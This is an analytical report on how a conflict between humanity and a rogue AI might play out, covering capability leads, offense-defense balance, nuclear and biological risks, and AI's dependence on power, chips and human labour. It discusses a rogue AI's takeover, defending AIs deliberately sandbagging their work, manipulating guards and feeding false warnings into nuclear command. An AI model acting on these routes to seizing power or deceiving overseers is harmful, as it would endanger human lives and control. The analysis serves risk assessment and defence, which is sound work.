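| 30 | 6 | 18 |
| 300 | 60 | 180 |
| 3,000 | 600 | 1,800 |

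Only a project that makes 30% of the discoveries in the fastest world passes 900. The calculation overstates the leader's advantage because it leaves out rivals' secrets and the chance that rivals make the same discoveries independently. After his correction, Kokotajlo guessed that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. He still thought such an advantage was probably more likely with AI than it had been in the past.

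A new idea gives a side power only once that side can use it, and some ideas take much longer to use than others. A rogue AI could exploit a newly discovered software flaw within seconds, but a new aircraft might take years to build, and by then an opponent six months behind could have a similar design. Pruet and colleagues describe how research could also make existing equipment obsolete. They imagine AI speeding up research on undersea sensors tenfold by 2030, which would produce a century of progress by 2040, before the last of America's planned nuclear submarines had gone on its first deployment. At that rate, a one-year lead would equal ten years of ordinary progress, provided the leading side could build the sensors.

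### Leads that grow by themselves

Economic strength could also make an early lead permanent. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models a leading and a following bloc of countries. The blocs may differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. The leader has a *decisive economic advantage* when these differences reinforce one another until no policy open to the follower would let it catch up.

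Better AI is worth using more widely, and wide use generates experience that improves the AI and income that pays for more data centres. Meanwhile, the follower copies the leader's methods and invests to catch up. The gap grows or shrinks depending on which effects are stronger.

An example much simpler than RAND's model shows how two gaps that would each shrink on their own can grow when each widens the other. Suppose the leader is 10 points ahead in quality and 10 points ahead in use, and copying removes 20% of each gap every year. If each point of one gap adds 0.1 points a year to the other, both gaps fall to 9 after a year (10 − 2 + 1). If each point adds 0.3, both rise to 11 after a year and to about 26 after ten years.

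Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions. In some, copying eliminated the early lead, while in others even a modest lead grew into extreme dominance. AI that rapidly improves itself was enough to produce such dominance, but use and investment could also produce it without self-improving AI. The follower did much better if it acted while the gap was small. Acting late helped least when self-improving AI was driving the gap.

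The model does not cover loss of control, and it assumes that AI can replace human workers completely and that people can deploy it reliably. Its logic could favour either side in a conflict with a rogue AI. A rogue AI on stolen servers might be more capable than its opponents' AI, but it would start with far less hardware and income than they had, and they could use these resources to catch up. After a gradual handover, the AI side would have more of both because AI would already run most of the economy.

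### How far behind the followers are now

The best available figures compare *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, with the best closed models, which companies sell access to. The comparison gives a rough idea of what people could still use if the leading companies' systems turned against them or went offline.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag as the time since a public closed model first reached its score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when its weights were released in November. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, and a new closed model can widen it again. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* recounts how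 the open model Mixtral moved closer to GPT-4 in late 2023, but OpenAI's next two models then pulled ahead.

Open models lag further behind closed ones in hacking and cyber defence, which might matter more in a conflict. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, performs about as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found a gap of four to seven months for slightly older open models. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025.

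The measured gap also depends on the tests used. Epoch AI finds that open models have trailed by an average of four months on its general index since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an older comparison using 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers may have trained open models on questions like the public ones, which would make those models look better than they are.

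METR's measure of progress gives some sense of what these gaps mean. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that AI *time horizons* were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. At that rate, a lead of *m* months corresponds to a time horizon 2^(*m*/3.6) times as long, which is about 1.8 times for three months and 3.8 times for seven.

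Public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours in METR's tests. At this rate, a model three months behind would manage about 15 hours, and one seven months behind about 7. These figures are only illustrative, because Raschka and Epoch AI did not measure time horizons, METR's tasks are largely about software, and open models may improve at a different pace. A model with twice the time horizon is also not twice as likely to win a war, and the side with the weaker model might be able to run many more copies of it.

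People might not have to rely on open models, because if a rogue AI came from one company, the others could still have comparable models. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model were tied for first on Epoch AI's index, and that Google's best model was closer to the top than at any time since February.

These comparisons leave out models that companies have not released. Raschka notes that these private models may have reached the same scores earlier. The most dangerous rogue AI could well be one of them, as Agent-4 is in AI 2027. If its developer had kept it private for four months before release, an open model three months behind the public ones would be seven months behind the rogue.

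### Catching up during the fighting

A rogue AI's lead in capability at the start of a war might not last. If it had lost access to large data centres, it could keep running but would struggle to train a much better version of itself. Its opponents could go on training, and if they kept up their earlier pace, they would close a three-month gap in roughly three months. So if the rogue survives the first weeks, people's prospects may be better than the early results suggest.

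But people might have to switch off their own data centres to keep the rogue from using them. Both sides would then be stuck with the models they had, and the original gap could last as long as the shutdown. The rogue could also try to steal new models as people finished them, and people who captured a server might find a complete copy of the rogue on it. Unlike Manco's captured horses, the copy would have its own goals, so people could study it to learn how the rogue behaves but would be unwise to put it to work.

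### Whose side would the defenders' AI be on?

Other capable AIs would help people counter a rogue AI only if they were loyal. Companies train their models in similar ways on much of the same text, so a flaw that made one model turn against people might exist in others. Developers also use AI to build its successors, and this could pass the flaw on. A company whose best model had gone rogue would still have the weights, so it could run an equally capable copy against the rogue model, but it couldn't trust that copy.

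The rebellion would be evidence that other models are disloyal too. Suppose people think current training methods are equally likely to be sound or flawed, and that 5% of advanced models are disloyal if the methods are sound and 80% if they are flawed. Before any rebellion, they should give each model about a 43% chance of being disloyal. After one rebels, they should be about 94% sure that the methods are flawed and raise their estimate for the next model to about 76%. The starting numbers are invented, but any shared cause of disloyalty would have the same kind of effect.

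Disloyal AI defenders whose goals differed from the rogue's might fight both it and the people who deployed them, which could prolong the conflict. If they shared the rogue's goals and managed to coordinate, they could deliberately do their defensive work badly. People would then seem well defended until they were attacked, and the war could be very short.

People could fall back on older models, which they have had more time to test and which may be too weak to hide a plan. But when progress is fast, older models are much less capable. At METR's rate, a model a year behind the rogue would have a time horizon only a tenth as long. Developers could instead train some loyal models separately, with different data and methods. These would probably be less capable than the best models, and they would have to be ready before the fighting began.

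## Whether attack or defence has the advantage

If defending were much easier than attacking, people could hold out for years against a rogue AI somewhat better than their own. If attacking were easier, even people with better AI than the rogue's might lose in a day. Political scientists use the term *offense-defense balance* for how much an attacker must spend to succeed compared with what a defender must spend to prevent it. An old rule of thumb for land wars is that an attacker needs about three times the defender's strength at the point where it tries to break through.

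### A useful idea that is hard to measure

The classic account of the balance between attack and defence is Robert Jervis's 1978 article, *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, explain that Jervis meant both how far spending on attack goes against spending on defence and how much a side gains by moving first. The easier attack is, the more threatened each country feels, and the more reason it has to strike first.

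Most later writers treat the advantage of moving first as separate from the advantage of attack over defence. In a conflict with AI, the two could differ a lot. A rogue AI might seize thousands of servers by surprise on the first morning, but each further server could be harder to seize as people changed passwords and unplugged machines.

Critics of offense-defense theory complain that the balance has no agreed definition and can't be measured. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, responded by defining it in terms of what it costs an attacker to take territory, compared with the cost of the defender's forces. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, still asked whether any meaningful balance substantially affects how likely or severe wars are.

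These doubts are stronger for AI, which may not be trying to take territory. Even money is a poor measure in cyber conflict. Lohn (2025) reports in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that published estimates of what an attack costs differ by a factor of a million. Lohn thinks that defining a single balance is probably neither possible nor useful. It makes more sense to ask about one kind of attack on one kind of target, and the answers for computer networks, nuclear submarines and disease are quite different.

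Misjudging whether attack or defence has the advantage can prolong a war. Historians often say that European governments failed to foresee the grinding war of 1914–18 because they had not noticed how much machine guns and barbed wire favoured the defender.

### Why a strong attack doesn't always mean a short war

*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* connects the balance between attack and defence to the length of wars. In its model, two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. When defence has a large advantage, attacks are difficult and peace is cheap to maintain. When attack has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be smaller, quicker and less costly. A moderate advantage for attack is the worst case, because states must arm heavily to deter each other, and the wars that still happen are large.

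The model is about states, and a "less costly" war might still end in human extinction if the winner were a rogue AI. Its result on speed also depends on what an attack achieves, because an attack brings a quick end only if it prevents retaliation and recovery. Britain and Germany could bomb each other's cities from 1940, but neither could stop the other from bombing back or repairing its factories, and their war lasted until 1945.

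Recovery can be fast even after a severe attack. Suppose a rogue AI disables 90% of a country's power stations, and engineers can double the number running each week. All of them will be running again in under four weeks, or in about ten weeks if the AI disables 99.9%. Within that time the AI has to attack again or win in some other way, and by then the engineers will know something about its methods. Physical damage would slow recovery much more than a software fault, since a wrecked transformer can take months to replace.

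### What happens as both sides invest more

A rogue AI could add attackers quickly by starting more copies, and so could people with loyal AI. Garfinkel and Dafoe modelled two cases in detail, ground invasions and software flaws, and found that when both sides increase their efforts together, the increase first helps the attacker and later helps the defender.

For example, a wall along half a border is nearly useless because attackers can go around it, but doubling its length closes the gap. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian frontier, partly because of cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940. If both countries had spent twice as much, France might have fared better.

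The same thing happens with *zero days*, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Suppose a system has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random, and the defender independently finds *D* and fixes them. As long as neither number exceeds *N*, the attacker can expect to have

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

flaws left to use. With 100 flaws and equal effort, the attacker does best when each side finds half of them.

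| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Flaws the attacker can use if every fix is installed | Flaws the attacker can use if half the fixes are installed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 16 | 18 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 80 | 16 | 48 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 |

The last column accounts for something the original model leaves out, which is that finding a flaw protects nobody until someone installs the fix. If users install only half of the fixes, better tools for finding flaws keep helping the attacker down to the last row of the table and never start to favour the defender. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes a similar point about organisations that are slow to protect themselves. The conclusion that heavy investment helps the defender depends on defenders making that investment.

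Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that the attacker and defender find flaws independently, but similar AI tools might find many of the same ones, which would help the defender. Their other assumption is that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime. AI now writes a great deal of software, which would help the attacker because defenders would have to find flaws faster than AI creates them.

Missile defence probably never reaches the stage where the defender benefits when both sides add more weapons. Suppose each interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping the one missile it is aimed at, and every missile that gets through hits. Ten missiles against ten interceptors produce one hit on average, but 1,000 against 1,000 produce 100, enough to sink a ship that could survive one. Large numbers of interceptors would get in each other's way before they could form a solid shield. Garfinkel and Dafoe think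 defensive drones might form one, because they can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn, but they are far from certain.

If the pattern for software holds, an AI would do best to attack while people had found only some of the flaws in their own defences. If an early attack failed to defeat them, a long war could follow as both sides put more copies to work and fixed their remaining flaws.

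### How AI changes cyber conflict

Lohn's study is the most systematic attempt to work out whether AI will help hackers or the people they attack. Lohn collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict, nine that defenders do, and 48 other claims about what cyber conflict is like, then considers how AI might affect each. The study lists 44 likely effects but does not identify an overall winner. Lohn calls the individual judgments preliminary, and several now look dated, but the reasoning helps in thinking about a rogue AI.

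Defenders control the computers and network where the fight takes place. They can run the largest models on their own hardware and let them monitor everything that happens on the network. An attacking agent inside their system must either work with the memory and computing power it can use unnoticed or send data to a distant server and risk detection. Defenders can also disconnect a machine they cannot protect.

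Somebody has to agree to disconnect a system, and a hospital can't switch off its patient records every time a monitor raises an alarm. A faulty update can also do as much damage as an attack. Organisations have historically taken much longer to install fixes than developers took to write them, so Lohn expects AI to help more by testing updates than by writing them faster. A rogue AI could update its own servers at once because it wouldn't have to persuade managers or worry about upsetting customers.

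AI could also give attackers a way to make many systems fail at once. If a few models write most of the world's software, they may introduce the same weakness into thousands of products. A company whose staff can no longer run its equipment by hand, such as a power grid operator, could not keep it going if the software failed.

Speed gives an attacker only a limited advantage, because AI can greatly shorten slow tasks such as finding a flaw, but copying or encrypting a large disk takes about as long as before. The number of attempts may matter more. If each attempt to break in has a 1% chance of working, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. One success is enough to steal a file, but shutting down a country's electricity, telephones and military command at the same moment requires many, and every failed attempt might warn the defenders.

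Cyberattacks have so far had little effect on the outcome of wars, and they played a limited part in Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Lohn suggests this may be partly because the major powers wanted to avoid escalation. A rogue AI might not share that aim, so the record is weaker evidence of how it would behave than of how a government would.

Hackers also tend to use a secret flaw before somebody else finds it. If flaws were discovered faster, the pressure to use them early would grow, unless AI also kept supplying new ones. An AI whose plan relied on a few flaws might have to attack earlier than it would like.

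### The evidence of autumn 2026

In September, Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that attackers could use AI more freely than defenders, because autonomous defences were not yet reliable enough. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, adds that over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached real systems during security tests. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. A rogue AI might therefore make considerable progress in an attack without discovering anything new.

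Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers, received fixes for more than a thousand flaws in October alone. Large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. Finding so many flaws could help defenders, who can't fix those they don't know about.

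Martin reported in September that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates since the early summer. But a fix still has to reach every machine that needs it, and people have a reason to delay installing it if that can mean restarting equipment they are using.

At the beginning of November, experts had still not seen attacks rise in line with the discovery of vulnerabilities. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

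Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that attackers had started combining software built for authorised security testing with cheap open models. These tools worked faster than human hackers, searched exhaustively and learned from their failures immediately. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen. The tools were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that later ones might be built for stealth.

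Much less is known about damage. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some attacks caused downtime and others gave intruders a foothold inside a network. The footholds matter more here than the downtime, which is temporary, because an AI preparing a takeover would want thousands of them and would leave them unused until it was ready.

The balance between attack and defence may be changing again. In December the agency published a post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), that was much more urgent than its advice a week earlier about familiar weaknesses.

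On this evidence, a rogue AI's opening cyberattack could be very damaging, since so many organisations neglect basic security. People could probably repair much of the damage in the following weeks, because they already know how to close most of the holes. This suggests a bad first week followed by a longer fight, provided the AI had no second weapon ready.

### Nuclear weapons and the limits of a large lead

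Computer networks are full of flaws, but governments designed their nuclear forces to survive a surprise attack and respond with a devastating nuclear strike, an ability known as *second-strike capability*. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez in November 2025, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued that this capability limits what even a country with a huge lead in AI could impose on its rivals. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States can't dictate terms to Russia on matters over which Russia would risk nuclear war.

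A country with superior AI could try to escape this limit by finding and destroying all of its opponent's weapons at once, cutting the communications through which leaders order a launch, or building missile defences that stop whatever is left.

Submarines make the first approach extremely hard. They can stay underwater for months in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Radar barely works in seawater, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with one another. AI could combine faint signals from thousands of sensors to find them, but the other side could play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. On land, the other side could hide mobile launchers under netting, build dummies or drive the launchers faster.

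An attacker would also need near-perfect results. Suppose a country has eight submarines at sea and its opponent has a 90% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all eight is 43%. If the chance for each submarine rises to 99%, the chance of destroying all eight rises to 92%. That still leaves an 8% chance that at least one survives, and a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. The attacker could not rehearse against the real target, so it could not be sure that its 99% estimate was right.

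Winter-Levy and Lalwani take the possibility of very fast AI progress seriously. If an attacker's abilities improved faster than its opponent could adapt, there might be a dangerous period in which a first strike looked possible. The opponent might not notice that better software had begun to find submarines in data the attacker was already collecting, though it would notice an ocean full of new sensors.

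An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, predicts that AI will speed up this contest between hiding and finding without ending it. AI could control underwater drones that imitate a submarine, or it could insert false pictures into a satellite feed. Any lead might be brief and hard for either side to recognise while it lasted. This uncertainty could discourage two nuclear states from attacking each other, or encourage both to build more weapons.

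### Deterring an opponent without cities

These arguments are about governments, which have populations and territory to lose. Goldstein notes that a rogue AI might have neither. A submarine captain can't usefully threaten to punish an AI using servers in London by destroying the city. If the AI also had copies in a dozen other countries, retaliation might kill millions of people and leave the AI running.

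Nuclear weapons would deter an AI better if it kept what it valued in a few isolated places. For example, it might depend on one large complex of chip factories and power stations, or care deeply about a project that a war would ruin. Even then, people would have to know what it valued and convince it that they would fire.

The orders to fire are another weak point. A bunker 700 metres underground may survive a bomb, but its occupants still need trustworthy information and a way to reach their forces. The American nuclear command network includes more than 250 separate systems on the ground, at sea, in the air and in space. AI could imitate a commander's voice or feed false warnings into these systems. A rogue AI might not need to launch weapons itself if it could persuade two governments that each was attacking the other.

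Some governments may want more automation so that an enemy cannot prevent them from retaliating. Russia has reportedly kept Perimeter, a partly automatic Soviet system designed to pass on launch authority if an attack cuts off the leadership. North Korea announced in 2022 that an attack on its command system would trigger an automatic strike. Such arrangements might deter another state, but against a rogue AI they would remove people who could have questioned a false alarm.

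If an AI acquired nuclear weapons, each side might be able to destroy what the other needed but not prevent retaliation. The likely result would be a long stand-off, perhaps with very little fighting. It could end suddenly if either side believed it had found all of the other's weapons.

### Biological attack

Disease is a more worrying case because AI systems can't catch it, so an attack with a pathogen would be one-sided in a way that a nuclear or cyber war would not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study that found that attack currently has the advantage over defence in biology, and that AI may increase that advantage.

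Defenders with better AI might still be at a disadvantage. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a disease that a somewhat weaker model designed. Testing a cure, manufacturing it and giving it to people also take time, and faster research can save only some of that time.

A biological attack would not necessarily end the conflict quickly. Isolation, protective equipment and clean air could keep some people alive, though perhaps too few to run power stations or armies. The attack would also kill workers the AI might still need.

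### Can defences hold against a superintelligence?

These differences would matter very little if a superintelligence could defeat any safeguard people devised. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, a summary of their report for RAND, Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue against treating it as all-powerful. However clever it is, it can't do a calculation that needs more energy than it has, recover information that isn't there or move matter without some physical means. They propose basing safeguards on these limits, as engineers already do when they protect a system against human attackers.

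In one of their examples, Alice and Bob try to keep a message secret from an AI that grows more capable at every step, and they add protections in response. They store their keys offline, shield their equipment against stray radio signals and adopt codes designed to resist quantum computers. Finally they use a *one-time pad*, a random key that is as long as the message and that they never reuse.

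The last step works no matter how intelligent the listener is. Suppose Alice wants to send the digit 4 and the secret key is 8. She adds them, drops the tens and sends 2. Anyone who intercepts the 2 learns nothing about the original digit, because each of the ten possible keys was equally likely and each would turn the 2 back into a different digit. To read the message, the AI would have to get the key.

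An AI might get the key by deceiving or persuading the person who guards it. Vermeer and Heitzenrater answer that persuasion is uncertain and that a failed attempt may expose the AI. They recommend requiring several people to act together. If an AI had a 20% chance of winning over each of three guards, and all three had to agree, its chance of getting the key would be 0.8%. This assumes the three chances are independent, but one convincing forged order from a minister could fool all three guards.

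Vermeer and Heitzenrater present this as a hypothesis to test. They suggest that a defence could block some attacks, slow down others and make them easier to detect, though they do not promise that it would hold for ever. Delay could turn a sudden takeover into a drawn-out contest. It could also deter an AI from trying, because the AI would have to survive for longer after people realised what was happening.

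### Defences have to be in place beforehand

A message between two people is much easier to protect than a country. Power grids, waterworks, laboratories, weapons stores and millions of connected cars would all need protection, and an attacker can choose the weakest. If 10,000 sites each had three guards and an AI had a 0.8% chance of getting into each site, it could expect to get into about 80. It would also fail at about 9,920, and a few guards who reported the attempts could alert the rest. The warning would help only if the attempts were spread over days, because it would come too late if they all happened within the same hour.

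Existing protections have also sometimes failed against human attackers. Iran's nuclear plant at Natanz was not connected to the internet, but the Stuxnet attack, generally attributed to the United States and Israel, reached it using four previously unknown flaws in Windows. A superintelligence might also discover an effect in physics or biology that nobody had thought to guard against. Fundamental limits would still apply to it, but people's defences would have been designed for other kinds of attack.

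Time is the harder constraint because replacing old equipment in hospitals and power stations takes years, and AI could become far more capable in that time. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* stresses that people must develop the tools for a crisis long before it. Safeguards can also weaken without an attack. For example, a rule that three people must approve an order stops working once each of them lets an AI assistant decide. If people gradually hand over decisions in this way, they could undo years of preparation.

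Lohn thinks even modest progress in AI could let it repair large amounts of old code that nobody has time or patience to check, and take over routine security for small organisations that can't afford experts. The same tools would help attackers find flaws, but defenders who used them first would have a head start. Much of the spending on these defences would pay for itself by stopping ordinary criminals, so governments don't need to agree about rogue AI before they begin.

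Defenders could also start by protecting what they would need in order to recover, instead of trying to protect everything. Nuclear states keep a few submarines hidden because they can't shield every city. Similarly, a government could keep some trained engineers, spare transformers and radios that work without the internet, so that it could restart a power grid even after losing most of it.

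## What AI needs from the physical world

A rogue AI would need many of the same engineers, electrical transformers and power stations that people would need to recover from its attack. If everyone who supplies AI with electricity and cooling stopped work tomorrow, most AI would stop running within days, but a halt in chip production alone might not matter for years.

| What AI needs | Who provides it now | How concentrated it is | When AI would suffer if they stopped |
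|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Plant operators, fuel suppliers, line crews | Thousands of plants joined in a few large grids | Hours to days |
| Cooling | Data-centre technicians, water companies | Separate equipment at each site | Minutes after a major failure |
| Repair | Site engineers, manufacturers' technicians | A few makers of specialised parts | Weeks to months |
| New chips | Chip designers and factory engineers | Mostly one company, TSMC in Taiwan | Years, though growth would stop much sooner |
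| Chip-making machines | Engineers at ASML and its suppliers | One Dutch company for the most advanced type | Years |
| Minerals | Miners and refinery workers | Very concentrated for a few, such as the purest quartz | Months to years |
| Transport | Sailors, drivers, pilots, dockers | A few major ports and straits | Days to weeks for fuel, years for chips |

These times are rough estimates, and they assume that everyone stops working at once and no machines take over their work. Stockpiles can make a supply chain with few sources less fragile than it looks. In September 2024, a hurricane closed the mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina, which supply most of the world's purest quartz for chipmaking. The mines reopened within weeks, and chip factories kept running while they were closed.

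### Electricity would fail first

Una, a power engineer who wrote for the column The Straight Dope, answered a reader who asked how long the power would stay on if zombies overran North America. Many coal plants would shut down within 12 to 18 hours, because operators typically have to deal with a critical alarm every one to three hours. Gas plants would last until their pipelines lost pressure, perhaps one to three days. Nuclear plants might run for a few days to a week, and dams for days or weeks. The grid connecting them would probably fail before the longest-lasting plants did, and Una guessed that most of the United States and Canada would lose power within 24 hours.

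That is an informed guess from a time when coal produced about half of American electricity, compared with less than a fifth now. Real emergencies show how much depends on people making quick decisions. In August 2003, a blackout shut down more than 265 North American power plants within a few hours, but operators kept part of western New York running and later used it to restart the rest. In February 2021, according to The Texas Tribune (2021), operators narrowly prevented uncontrolled blackouts across Texas by cutting power to customers.

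An AI with access to the controls could make such decisions itself, perhaps better than people do, but it would still need someone to replace a burnt-out transformer or clear a fallen tree from a line. Plants also run into trouble long before everyone is gone. EPRI, an electricity research institute, says a plant might start housing its essential workers on site after losing, for example, 40% of its control-room operators or 20% of the staff who maintain its instruments.

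A data centre with its own power supply could outlast the grid. *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers* (2025) describes sites that would get 90% of their power from the sun and 10% from natural gas. Tom's Hardware points out that on-site generators still need fuel, spare parts and staff. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that investors know little about how reliable off-grid sites are. But a rogue AI that only wanted to survive wouldn't need to run every chip day and night, as the sites' owners want to. It could do without the gas and switch most of its chips off after sunset.

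An AI could also cause less wear on the equipment. An energy executive told Fortune (2026) that a large data centre can draw as much power as Boston, and that half of that demand can disappear and return every few seconds. These swings wear out electrical equipment and are worst when thousands of chips train a new model together. An AI that gave up training would avoid most of them, but it would fall behind any opponent that kept training.

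### How long would the chips last?

Most AI runs on chips called GPUs, which fail fairly slowly. When Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on about 16,000 of them, it recorded 148 faulty GPUs and 72 faults in their memory over 54 days, according to figures collected by Lockwood. At that rate, about 9% of the GPUs would fail each year, and half would be left after about seven years if nobody replaced them.

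Meta has since measured a lower rate. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Faults in the GPUs or their memory caused about 32% of these. With eight GPUs in each server, that means about 3.3% of GPUs develop a fault each year. If every fault permanently disabled a GPU, half would still work after about 21 years. Losses may be slower than this, because a restart clears some faults.

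But a working GPU is useless in a broken server. Hardware faults of all kinds, including those in disks and network cables, caused 78% of the interruptions. If each of those faults had permanently disabled a whole server, half the servers would have been lost in about a year.

| What fails for good | Loss per year | Time until half are left |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPUs, at the rate in Meta's newer job | 3.3% | 21 years |
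| GPUs, at the Llama 3.1 rate | 9% | 7 years |
| GPUs, at an estimate from the Titan supercomputer | 26% | 2.3 years |
| A whole server for every hardware fault in Meta's newer job | 48% | 1 year |

The estimate for the Titan supercomputer, which ran from 2012 to 2019, comes from *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation. Goedecke finds in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* that over 95% of Titan's best-cooled GPUs survived for three years. Whether anyone can do ordinary repairs therefore matters more than how long a chip can last.

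Software can work around many faults without repairing them. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a system of about 2,000 AI chips that recovered automatically from 43% of hardware failures in March 2025 and 98% in July. Repairs still depended on when outside technicians could come. Small faults can also last because nobody is watching for them, as with a memory error that persisted for 17 days on a supercomputer (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025, *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*).

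### Surviving, holding power and growing

An AI that only has to survive could run a few copies of itself at one site with solar panels, a store of spare servers and a handful of technicians. Holding power over a country takes far more labour. The AI would have to keep communications and weapons working, watch for resistance, and supply food and electricity to any people whose work it needed. To grow, it would eventually need its entire supply chain, including the industries that supply other industries.

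Data centre capacity grows slowly even when everyone cooperates. A new data centre can open within a year, but its power infrastructure could take a decade, according to 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build*. An AI could postpone the problem by making smaller versions of itself to fit more copies on the same chips, but it would eventually run out of ways to save space.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, defined a *self-sufficient AI* population as AI systems, together with their chips, power stations, factories and robots, that could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She thinks such a population could exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten.

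Cotra's definition depends on what people have built as well as on how clever the AI is. A brilliant model would not meet it if people still maintained the power stations and there were too few robots to take over. Cotra expects this gap to close quickly, because chipmakers and AI companies want to produce more and would automate their work as soon as they could. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years.

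People would still be useful to an AI that had just become self-sufficient. In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra uses *adequacy* to mean the point when machines can first produce anything at all in an industry without human help. Farming has not reached it, since today's tractors would harvest nothing if every farm worker stopped working. At that point, losing all the people would still be catastrophic for production. A newly self-sufficient AI could therefore survive killing everyone, but it would lose most of its industry and might take years to rebuild.

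### Why Cotra and Lee disagree

The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks Cotra's forecast is far too early. He and Cotra compared their reasons in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate the magazine Asterisk published in 2026. Lee gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it never arrives.

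Much of Lee's scepticism comes from watching robots spread more slowly than he expected. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots delivered lunch. They worked well, and he thought they would soon be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since then, but the robots are still not everywhere.

They also disagree about what holds robots back. Cotra suspects it is their minds, which AI companies are improving quickly. Lee is more worried about their bodies, especially the hands. People can pick up an egg or a heavy box without thinking because their hands have many touch sensors and can apply just the right force.

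Recent reports give Lee some support. *Tesla Reportedly Can't Get the Hands to Work on Its Optimus Robot* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the trouble one of the best-funded projects has had with its robot's hands. *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026) notes that an impressive demonstration video may show the only success in 100 attempts.

Binder (2026), however, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that crude hands can do a lot if they are controlled well. People with simple split-hook prostheses have farmed and welded, and operators have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s. Lee partly agrees. He thinks cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if people redesigned other machines to suit them, for instance with bigger knobs.

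Durability may be harder to get around. A human body can work for decades and heals when it is cut. *人形机器人的寿命短板* (彭, 2026), a Chinese article on the short lives of humanoid robots, cites the head of robot development at the warehouse company Geek+, who said that leading robot hands last for 300,000 to 500,000 grasps. A warehouse robot makes 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day, so it would wear them out in one to two months. Another company complained that some hands broke after lifting five kilograms about 50 times. The maker called that unusual and said its hands had lasted up to a million cycles under load in tests.

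Lee's other main argument is that chipmaking depends on tacit knowledge, the lack of which also slowed China's imitation of American stealth aircraft. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Much of what the industry's thousands of specialists know, such as which settings a particular machine needs, is not written down. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this work because automating it is profitable. She also expects AI to get better at working out unfamiliar jobs by trial and error. Her reply is stronger for chip factories than for their many obscure suppliers, which are less profitable to automate.

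Cotra and Lee disagree less about how many people AI needs now. Cotra guesses tens of millions, though nobody has counted. Lee expects that long before robots can do everything, an AI could run a society by giving instructions to people wearing cameras and earpieces. He doubts that a few thousand people would be enough, because the work is spread around the world. For example, if a crucial mineral comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine.

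### Counting the robots

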